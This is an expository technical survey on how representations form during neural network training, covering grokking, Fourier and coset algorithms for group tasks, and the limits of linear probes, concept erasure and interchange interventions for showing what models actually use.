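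The largest measured reorganisation of the readout occurred between steps 512 and about 1,600, within the first 1.1% of training. This window stood out against a statistical baseline in three Pythia models but not in another language model, OLMo-2 7B. Weight change measured without a dictionary also peaked early, slightly before this window. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, probes refitted on the readout rows could identify all 35 tested word categories, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

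He and colleagues tested whether the readout's learning speed matters by training small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate, with one run per model. Each fourfold increase moved the typical peak of a feature to an earlier saved checkpoint, from step 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between what a probe could decode and what the model's output expressed also closed sooner, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06.

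### The matrix BERT during training

Gopalani and colleagues used a simpler method to track the matrix BERT during training. They projected token embeddings from earlier checkpoints onto the top two principal components of the embeddings at step 50,000. These components separate numbers by sign and size. The embeddings were already close to their final layout well before the loss dropped at around step 15,000, which fits the model's copying during the plateau.

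Because the projection uses fixed directions, the match means the embeddings had the right structure along the directions the final model uses. A projection of the untrained embeddings is a useful control, because the final embeddings retain some of the initial random weights, which can influence their principal components.

The positional embeddings developed much later. In t-SNE plots, the column clusters of the final model appeared only from step 20,000, after the drop. The model already needs to know about columns when it begins to fill in missing cells, but a column component too weak to show in a t-SNE plot could still be strong enough for attention to use. In 768 dimensions, the standard BERT width, the squared distances between random vectors vary by about 5% from pair to pair. If sharing a column shortened them by 2%, the clusters would barely show. A column probe refitted at each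 checkpoint and tested on held-out rows might find the component earlier, because it pools evidence from many positions. Gopalani and colleagues reported probes only for trained models.

CKA would be a poor tool for comparing these checkpoints. Most of the number tokens in the vocabulary never occur in the data, and training uses no weight decay, so their embeddings never change. A CKA score over the whole vocabulary would mostly compare identical random vectors. There are only 49 positional embeddings, each with 768 coordinates, and without debiasing even two unrelated random sets of that size would score about 0.94.

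Gopalani and colleagues also replaced the query, key and value weights of the attention layers at step 4,000 with those from step 50,000. The error on missing cells barely changed, from 0.2236 to 0.2246. The error on visible cells rose from 0.00034 to about 0.005, which is still small. They concluded that attention has little effect on the output at step 4,000.

The transplant result is also consistent with another explanation. The late queries and keys are linear maps that pick out row and column information along particular directions of the hidden state. At step 4,000 the positional embeddings show no column clusters, so the late weights may have lacked the information they pick out. The result shows that good attention weights are not enough by themselves, but not whether the early model would improve if it also received the late positional embeddings.

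The opposite transplant put early attention weights into the final model. The error on visible cells rose from about 0.0001 to 0.00095, so the model still copied well without the attention weights it had learned.

In a third experiment, Gopalani and colleagues reset one kind of component at a time to random values and retrained it while holding everything else at its final value. Token embeddings and feedforward layers learned without a plateau. Attention layers had a plateau and then a sudden drop, which came earlier than in normal training. Positional embeddings had the longest plateau, with the drop just before step 40,000, more than twice as late as in normal training.

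The positional embeddings take longer to learn even though all the other components are already correct, possibly because the fixed attention weights read row and column information only along particular directions, which the new embeddings have to match. In normal training, the attention weights can adapt to the positional embeddings. The length of this plateau therefore measures how hard it is to fit positional embeddings to a finished model, not when normal training learns them. Still, both experiments suggest that the model learns position more slowly than token values.

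### Nearly parallel hidden states during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu looked for general signs of hidden progress in smaller transformers, using the task of adding neighbouring numbers modulo 17. Because they knew which inputs each output needs, they could measure how much of the attention went to the right places:

attention progress = Σ over correct pairs of |A_ij| / Σ over all pairs of |A_ij|

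A_ij is the attention that output position i gives to position j. The measure uses absolute values because this model's attention has no softmax and can be negative. The measure rose from near 0 to about 0.8, including a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling.

The same measure is harder to apply to the matrix BERT because nobody has established a correct attention pattern for it. One could use the share of attention that a cell gives to its own row and column, with a baseline of 13/49 (about 27%), the share under uniform attention.

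During the plateau, the hidden states of different output positions also became almost parallel. Their average cosine similarity, excluding the first position, rose to about 0.95 within the first steps and fell again as the model improved. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It was absent at the start of training and arose in the attention layer, since the vectors entering that layer did not collapse. The outputs became repetitive at the same time, and about 80% of them were equal to the next one.

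When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, the cosine peaked at about 0.6 and the model learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the collapse and the plateau. When they fixed the embeddings and attention at their final values, the remaining layers learned without a noticeable plateau. Fixing only the feedforward layer or only the embeddings did not remove the plateau.

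This is good evidence that learning where to attend is the slow step in these small models. In a variant of the matrix experiment that supports this, Gopalani and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT to read the incomplete matrix and then write out the full one. The GPT's loss dropped suddenly when it learned to copy visible cells, which it can only do with attention. The BERT doesn't need attention to copy, and its sudden drop came when it learned to fill in missing cells.

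Collapse also occurs early in the training of language models. Gopalani and Hu gave Pythia models 100 school-level science questions and compared the hidden states for the eight tokens each model generated. The average cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 in the untrained models and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest public checkpoint, and 0.43 at step 600. Many early outputs repeated a single token, so similar inputs could explain part of the effect. The results were similar when the models sampled tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one.

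A probe can still work after the hidden states collapse toward one direction. If we give each of the four hidden states from the first example a third coordinate of 6, their average cosine similarity becomes 0.93, but the probe (2, −1, 0) still predicts every target exactly. CKA between the old and new sets is exactly 1 because it subtracts the average vector first, so it would not detect the collapse.

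A probe fits poorly when the remaining differences between the vectors are small compared with its penalty λ. Suppose the first two coordinates also shrink tenfold, from ±1 to ±0.1. With λ = 1, the probe's predictions are about 4% as large as the targets, and its R² is 0.08. With λ = 0.001, the R² is 0.999. If a researcher used λ = 1 at every checkpoint, the R² would jump from 0.08 to 0.96 when the collapse ended, and the information would appear to have emerged then. Choosing λ by cross-validation at each checkpoint avoids this.

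Gopalani and Hu compared positions within the same sequence, so the shared part of the vectors can also differ from one input to the next. An intercept would not remove it, because an intercept is the same for all inputs. A probe for a property of the whole sequence could still succeed, but a probe for something that differs between tokens, such as the row of a cell, would depend on the small differences between the vectors.

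## Algebraic structure that appears before the model generalises

Matrix completion has a close relative in algebra. Take the table of a + b modulo 5, in which 5 is subtracted from every sum of 5 or more, and hide some of the cells:

```
 a\b   0  1  2  3  4
  0    0  ?  2  3  4
  1    1  2  ?  4  0
  2    ?  3  4  ?  1
  3    3  4  0  1  ?
  4    4  ?  1  2  3
```

The task is again to fill in missing cells, but here there is only one table, while the matrix BERT saw new matrices at every step. The network trains repeatedly on the same visible cells, so it can memorise them, and researchers test it on the hidden ones.

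Tables like this describe groups. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. One element leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, every element has an inverse, and the bracketing of a longer combination doesn't affect the result. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another, called S₅, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. Its table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells.

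Power, Burda and colleagues reported grokking on such tables in 2022. After the network fitted the visible cells, its accuracy on the hidden cells sometimes stayed near chance for thousands of steps before climbing to nearly 100%.

A linear probe for the answer can't succeed on vectors that only concatenate a representation of a with one of b. Each answer appears exactly once in every row and every column of the table, so the average vector is the same for all answers. A ridge probe fitted to the whole table would therefore make the same prediction for every cell. If a probe recovers the answer on held-out cells, the network must have combined a and b nonlinearly.

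### Adding numbers on a circle

In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had solved addition modulo 113. Its method places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them with the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

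```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

It then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 when c is the correct answer and lower for every other c. For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each unit is 72 degrees. The angles are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504, or 144 after subtracting a full turn. The scores for c = 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the answer is 2.

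For p = 113, a single frequency gives the best wrong answers a score of 0.998, only 0.0015 below the right answer. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer better. With k = 1 and k = 10 together, the margin is about 0.15.

This solution is also a low-rank factorisation. The p by p matrix with entries cos(w(a+b)) has rank 2, because it equals UVᵀ by the first identity, where row a of U is (cos wa, sin wa) and row b of V is (cos wb, −sin wb).

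The method needs products, which a simple network has to approximate. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, analyses a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden neuron has a frequency and two phases, φa and φb, which shift its waves along the number line:

```
neuron              = max(0, cos(wa − φa) + cos(wb − φb))
weight to answer c  = cos(wc − φa − φb)
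```

On average over random phases, the neuron adds 0.135·cos(w(a+b−c)) to the score of answer c, which is the Fourier score again. A single neuron is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.48 for the correct answer, so the method needs many neurons. Networks that Swaroop built by hand for p = 97 reached 37% accuracy with 64 neurons and 98% with 256. In trained networks of this kind, the input weights were closer to square waves than to cosines, but their phases followed the same rule.

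### Two accounts of permutations

Circles are not enough for S₅, where the order of combination matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use irreducible representations instead. These are group representations, as in the earlier rank experiments, that can't be split into smaller ones. In this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) that a representation ρ assigns to a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer by

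score(c) = trace of ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For addition, ρ(a) can be the 2 by 2 rotation by the angle wa, which makes the trace 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier solution is a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of one-hidden-layer network and reached a different conclusion. Suppose a neuron tests whether two reorderings in a row move object 5 to place 1. This happens exactly when the first reordering puts object 5 in some place and the second moves the contents of that place to place 1. The neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

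```
 place                                       1    2    3    4    5
 first reordering puts object 5 here        −4   −2    0    2    4
 second reordering moves this to place 1     4    2    0   −2   −4
```

The sum is zero only if the two places are the same. The 24 reorderings that leave object 5 where it is form a subgroup of S₅. Following each of them with the same further reordering gives a coset, which contains all the reorderings that put object 5 in a given place. There are 25 combinations of object and place, and together they identify every reordering.

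The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a negative sum gives the same output as a match. A second neuron with the opposite signs distinguishes the two cases. When Stander and colleagues replaced this cut-off with the absolute value, which makes one neuron enough, the mean loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. These results follow from the coset account, but it is hard to see why the matrix account would predict the improvement from absolute values.

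Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd. Much of the earlier evidence for the matrix account also fits an explanation based on cosets. Stander and colleagues proved that the number of cosets two elements share can correlate with the traces in the matrix account.

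A linear probe could not have settled this disagreement. Suppose a network represents a permutation of five objects as 25 yes-or-no values, one for whether each object moves to each position. One irreducible representation uses 4 by 4 matrices to describe how permutations act on five numbers that sum to zero, and the entries of these matrices are weighted sums of the 25 values. A linear probe for the entries would therefore succeed perfectly on this network even if the network never used the matrices.

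### Separating the representation from the readout

Both accounts describe fully trained networks. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz et al., 2026) studies the long delay before generalisation by splitting each network into an encoder, which is everything up to the last hidden state, and a readout, which is the final linear layer. Either part could cause poor test accuracy.

Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. Hidden states with the same correct answer form a cloud of points, and the clouds are projected onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the projected clouds at least half the time. A low value means that the answers are easy to tell apart even after projection onto a few random dimensions.

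The critical dimension can rise while the score of an ideal probe stays the same. Take two round clouds in the plane with centres at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best linear rule is right 97.7% of the time, and it does just as well if we stretch both clouds vertically to a standard deviation of 5. After projection onto a line at 45 degrees, however, accuracy is 92% for the round clouds and 65% for the stretched ones, so stretching raises the critical dimension.

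Chou and colleagues trained small transformers and networks without attention on three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition in S₅ and finding the parity of three hidden bits. For every combination of network and task, part of the fall in critical dimension came before test accuracy began to rise. This early part made up roughly 20% to 80% of the fall on training data and 5% to 50% on test data, averaged over three runs. They take this as evidence against a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" theory, in which the network's features hardly change until grokking begins.

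The test figures are more reliable than the training figures, because memorising the training pairs can by itself pull together those that share an answer. A fall on training data can therefore occur without the model learning a general rule. Chou and colleagues date the start of the rise to the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum. Chance is below 1% on both group tasks, so the model may already generalise a little in the "before" period.

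To judge the readout, they fit a new linear probe to the last hidden states at each checkpoint, using the network's training pairs and a strong penalty on large weights. If the probe does much better than the network's own readout on test pairs, the encoder already provides what is needed and the readout uses it badly. If both do badly, the problem may be in the encoder. This second inference is weaker because the probe learns from the hidden states of pairs the network has memorised, which may be arranged differently from the hidden states of new pairs.

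The clearest use of this comparison is on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Earlier work had reported grokking there in a network with greatly enlarged initial weights and only 1,000 training images. During the delay before test accuracy improved, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the encoder was getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and more images, the delay disappeared. A late jump in test accuracy therefore doesn't imply that useful structure was building up.

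For the group tasks, the evidence about the readout is a CKA score between the hidden states and the labels, which indicates how quickly a fresh readout would learn from those states. Before grokking, the score was much higher on training pairs than on test pairs, and this gap shrank as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in runs adjusted so that they did not grok, though most of those runs also had more training data.

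### Signals that come before grokking

The timing of a signal can depend on how the researcher arranges the data. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows this with multiplication modulo a prime, where every nonzero number is a power of a single number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, in positions 0 to 5. Adding the positions of 2 and 6 gives 2 + 3 = 5, and the number in position 5 is their product, 5. This discrete-logarithm order turns multiplication into addition, so the Fourier solution applies. A wave that is regular in this order looks scrambled in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

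Sivasankar averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer and found the strongest frequency in the resulting profile. The score is the share of units that agree on a frequency, adjusted for chance. Sixty transformers, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113, gave the following results:

- The score reached 0.5 in discrete-logarithm order before it did so in natural or random order in all 60 networks.
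- Untrained networks already score higher in discrete-logarithm order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level in each order, discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks per prime.
- The score reached 0.5 and stayed there between memorisation and grokking in 35 of 39 networks for the two smaller primes, but in only 12 of 20 for p = 113.

These results replace an earlier version of the paper, whose causal and predictive claims Sivasankar withdrew. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, across these and other groups, and its average lead was longer than the new signal's. The fact that a signal appears before grokking is therefore weak evidence that it has detected the general solution. The time at which the score rose was also only weakly correlated with when a run grokked, with a rank correlation of 0.18.

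*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses a geometric signal that requires no knowledge of the group. The signal is the average squared distance between the centres of the hidden states for different answers, divided by the average squared spread within each answer, measured on held-out pairs. The method raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

| Task | Alarm (step) | Test accuracy passes 95% (step) | Lead |
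|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Composition in S₅ | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. For multiplication modulo 97, Golwala trained eight networks, and the lead averaged 950 steps with a standard deviation of 250. The lead depends on the amount of training data. In single multiplication runs, the alarm came 3,400 steps early with 20% of the multiplication table and 500 steps late with 40%. On S₅, the total size of the weights gave a warning almost as early, 12,600 steps ahead.

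### Fourier peaks and readable residues

Golwala's ratio compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them, while a peak in a Fourier spectrum corresponds to only the distance between groups. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* how much this difference matters for language models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999.

List the embeddings in numerical order and take the Fourier transform. A peak at period 10 means that the average embedding differs between numbers with different last digits. A linear probe for the last digit, which is the residue modulo 10, also needs the numbers that share a digit to lie close enough together. Suppose the embedding of n is a single number:

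e(n) = 5·(last digit of n) + B·(n without its last digit)

With B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a linear classifier can separate all ten last digits. With B = 50, 7 lies at 35, 10 at 50 and 17 at 85. The last digits now repeat along the line, and no linear classifier can exceed 10.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The peak at period 10 is the same in both cases.

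Fu and colleagues also state that no linear probe beats chance without a peak. This is true of the logistic regression probes they fit, but the earlier linear rule for the rank of 2 by 2 matrices was right 69% of the time, even though both ranks had the same average matrix.

The same dissociation occurs in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but probes on its embeddings did no better than chance. The transformer's probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers tested the probes on numbers left out of the fit, which was essential because a probe with 1,024 coordinates could fit the labels of 1,000 numbers even if the embeddings didn't encode them.

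They then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurs. The peaks survived, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. So the frequency of numbers in text is enough to produce a peak, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

A circular probe tests directly for the clock arrangement. It maps each embedding linearly to a plane, keeps only its direction from the centre, and assigns it to the nearest of ten equally spaced directions. The probe identified the last digit of held-out numbers 84% of the time on a transformer trained only to add numbers of up to nine digits, and 11% of the time on one trained to add numbers of up to three digits.

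The two tasks differ in how the model receives the numbers. The vocabulary has one token for each number up to 999, so longer numbers take several tokens, and the model has to produce each output token as a sum modulo 1,000. Because 10 divides 1,000, last digits matter in these sums. In the three-digit task, every number and every sum fits into one token, so nothing wraps around. One of the three-digit runs generalised to new sums, but the residue probes on the three-digit models stayed near chance. A model can evidently learn to add without encoding the last digit in its embeddings in a form these probes can read.

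### A hidden algorithm or its ingredients

Swaroop makes the strongest claim of early structure. In some runs, Swaroop mislabelled up to 30% of the training pairs. At 30%, the finished networks got 0.40% of held-out pairs right, below the chance level of about 1%. Swaroop then read off each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, and replaced the network's weights with perfect waves with those values. The rebuilt networks reached 95.8% accuracy.

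The same procedure on random weights gave about 1%, so the perfect waves alone don't explain the result. Networks built from scratch with the same wave shapes and exactly correct phases reach 98.5% at this size, so the extracted phases must be close to correct. The result also holds early in training. When networks trained without wrong labels first reached 99% accuracy on their training pairs, their held-out accuracy was 0%, but the rebuilt versions averaged 85%.

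However, some of the accuracy comes from the rebuilding itself, which gives every neuron the same strength, removes the biases and keeps only one wave per set of weights. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy was similar for the finished networks. For networks that had only just memorised their training data, it fell from 67–86% to 37–63%, depending on the share of wrong labels. The evidence that memorisation hides a complete algorithm is therefore stronger for the finished noisy networks than for the early ones, which have good phases but still lack suitable strengths. Swaroop tested only addition in networks with one hidden layer.

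By other measures, the change appears later and more sudden. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and measured how concentrated the Fourier spectrum of its embeddings was in a few frequencies. Concentration stayed low during memorisation and rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network generalised.

The two findings come from different architectures, but they could both hold in a single network. Suppose one wave accounts for 15% of the variation in a set of 97 weights and the rest is random. The remaining 85% is spread over 48 frequencies, at just under 2% each, so the wave usually stands out as the strongest and its phase is typically off by only about 14 degrees, even though a measure of concentration would be low. Swaroop's method needs only the phase of the strongest wave, whereas the network's output depends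 on all of its weights.

Stander and colleagues followed one neuron in an S₅ network through a similar stage. At step 100,000, it responded strongly to one coset of a 20-element subgroup, but its values on the other cosets were widely scattered. By step 130,000, its value was nearly constant on each coset. A coset neuron gives the right answer only when its two inputs cancel, which requires precise values on all the cosets. A probe could therefore have detected the neuron's preference for one coset at step 100,000, before the neuron could do its part of the calculation.

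## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Information can be readable before a network can use it, as with the coset neuron, and some networks encode information they never use. Showing that a model uses information requires altering that information inside the model and finding that the output changes as predicted. A claim such as "the BERT uses the contents of a row to fill in a missing cell" therefore depends on four premises, and a probe can provide evidence for only two of them.

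| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Status for the row contents in the matrix BERT |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the target on held-out data | The probe's score | Good scores at layers 3 and 4 of the 12-layer version |
| Controls do not explain the score | Untrained networks, shuffled targets, the raw input | Partial, from the comparison between layers |
| Later layers read the direction that the probe found | An intervention on that direction | Untested |
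| Changing that direction changes the output as predicted | The same intervention, with the new output predicted in advance | Untested |

The last two premises differ because later layers can respond to a direction for some other purpose. An edit that disturbs the output shows only that later layers respond to the direction. To show that the model uses the direction to represent the row's contents, the edit has to change the output to the value that fits the new row.

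A probe's score doesn't show which direction the model reads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. Suppose a hidden state holds a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate predicts y perfectly on new data and passes every control, but the model never uses that coordinate.

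### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which one property was useless for the task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer.

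They next probed the network's sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both the present and the past. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe reached 82.8% on one of their recurrent networks and 82.9% on the same network trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense. Probes could also tell whether the subject or object was singular about as well after training that made this irrelevant.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random initial vectors, tense accuracy in the same network fell to 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after mixed training. Both are above chance, but an untrained network might have done as well, especially since the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units.

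Ravichander and colleagues avoided the problem of pretrained vectors by using a synthetic task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still identify the strings containing a c with accuracy well above chance. When they made the sentence vectors smaller, the probe's accuracy fell but the network's accuracy on the task stayed the same. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it, and a row's seven numbers take up little of a 768-dimensional hidden state.

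### Removing a property

If a model needs a property, deleting it from the hidden states should damage the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT in this way, using a form of concept erasure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the hidden states.
2. Subtract from each hidden state its component along the classifier's direction. For a direction w of length 1, this gives h′ = h − (h·w)w.
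3. Fit a new classifier to the altered states and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered states and measure its accuracy.

Deleting directions can reduce accuracy regardless of what they encode, so one control deletes the same number of random directions. Another adds the correct labels for the property back to the altered states and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

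Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states just before the layer that predicts words. Without the erasure, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly, since its input included the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
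| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases easily, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure.

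At one end of the table, erasing grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. At the other end, the phrase result depended on the setting. When the model had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, erasing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it cannot see the word.

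### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe's direction can mix the property with information the model needs for its task, even when the property's own coordinates are enough for a perfect probe.

A probe can find a property that the model does not use. For example, suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state holds the information for the task and the second holds the property. A classifier for the task reads only the sign of the first coordinate, so it does not use the property.

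```
 task   property   hidden state   after erasure
  +        +         ( 1,  2)        ( 0,  0)
  −        +         (−1,  3)        (−2,  1)
  +        −         ( 1, −3)        ( 2, −1)
  −        −         (−1, −2)        ( 0,  0)
```

The second coordinate alone separates the two property classes, with the nearest points 2 away from the boundary. A maximum-margin classifier places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. It therefore also uses the first coordinate, because the direction (1, 2) puts every point √5, or about 2.24, from the boundary. Deleting that direction removes the task information from two of the four states. The task classifier fails on those states, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the property.

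Kumar and colleagues saw the same failure in trained classifiers. They made sure that each task classifier did not use the property, then erased the property by iterative projection. On a synthetic text task, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when the task and property were more strongly correlated. On a sentence-inference task, accuracy also fell to chance unless the task and property were uncorrelated.

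More precise erasure methods address part of the objection. Mean projection deletes the directions that separate each class's average from the average of all other classes, so it needs only one direction per class. In the four-state example, the averages of the two property classes are (0, 2.5) and (0, −2.5), so mean projection deletes only the second coordinate. It still removes some task information if task and property are correlated. If they agreed in four out of five cases, the averages would be (0.6, 2.2) and (−0.6, −2.2), and the deleted direction would again include some of the task.

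Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with mean projection and with LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property. Their replication of the original method undermined two of the earlier findings, because deleting random directions reduced word accuracy more than erasing the property did. Accuracy was 8.7% after erasing grammatical relations and 4.7% after deleting random directions. For the 45 parts of speech, the figures were 14.6% and 4.9%.

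Removing grammatical relations with mean projection lowered accuracy to 79.5%, and removing the 45 parts of speech lowered it to 65.4%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a point. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 86.8% and 71.0%. BERT seems to use these properties, but removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

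### Why editing a few directions can mislead

Many studies delete only the direction that a probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, the information remained after that deletion. A probe refitted to the altered states recovered the original accuracy in almost every run on three sequence tasks: tracking parity, composing elements of S₃, and counting the depth of nested brackets. In the (y, y) example, deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The output collapses if the model uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

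Deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and S₃. Deleting directions repeatedly removed 78–98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten task-architecture combinations. The deletions stopped when a new probe did little better than chance or the procedure reached its limit of 100. Deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by at most 4%.

Most of this result follows from the set-up. The probe target was the network's own answer, and the edited layer was usually the last of four, followed only by a normalisation step and a linear output layer. Once no linear probe can find the answer, a linear output layer can recover little of it. The bracket task is a better test because the transformer was edited after its first layer. Deleting 32 of the 128 dimensions there removed 83% of its above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions removed 4%.

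An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a subspace can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. For example, suppose three coordinates of a hidden state are (x, 0, x), where x is 1 or −1, and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs, so the output equals the third.

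Suppose we replace the component of a state with x = −1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with that of a state with x = 1. The state (−1, 0, −1) becomes (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to 1. The coordinate the model normally reads has not changed, but the new output could be mistaken for proof that the model reads x along that direction. A ridge probe would not choose this direction, because it gives no weight to a coordinate that never varies. The mistake is more likely with directions that researchers optimise to have a large effect on the output.

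A failed edit does not prove that the model ignores what a probe finds. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's direction to the hidden states at one layer of a language model had no effect on its behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the edit's effect on the hidden states faded after a few layers. The same edit made over a range of layers persisted to the output.

### Probe directions and causal effects

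Emneby and colleagues provide the most careful recent comparison between what a direction predicts and what it does. In one experiment they probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people and tested each direction with an interchange. They ran the model on a base person and a source person born in another decade, then gave the base state the source's value along the direction v:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

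If the model reads the birth year along v, its answer should move to the source's decade.

| Direction | Probe error | Error after the interchange |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to change the answer | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The error is 13.7 with no interchange, so the direction found by the most accurate probe has no effect. The ridge probe's direction was within 26 degrees of that of the probe trained on the model's answers, while the unpenalised probe's was 85 degrees away.

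Testing on held-out data would have revealed the problem with the unpenalised probe on Llama, where its error rose to 0.38 on new people, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. It would not have revealed the problem in a second experiment, on a small transformer that has to track the probabilities of three hidden states. There, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but its directions had almost no effect on the output.

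This happens because low-variance directions dominate an unpenalised probe. Real inputs barely differ along them, so swapping one input's value for another's hardly changes the hidden state. The result therefore applies only to the probe's direction, as both models use the target along other directions. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ by the effect of the interchange, which gives the ridge probe some advantage, but they chose among only about a dozen values.

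Other recent experiments found decodable directions with no effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions meant to track whether a language model gives in and changes its answer. Deleting a direction with a statistically significant score of 0.632 changed nothing, and neither did deleting one that scored 0.710. Deleting one that scored 0.778 made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separated the parts of Gemma-2-2B that feed a probe from those that feed the output. Disabling the parts that feed only the probe changed the probe's score but never the model's most likely next word.

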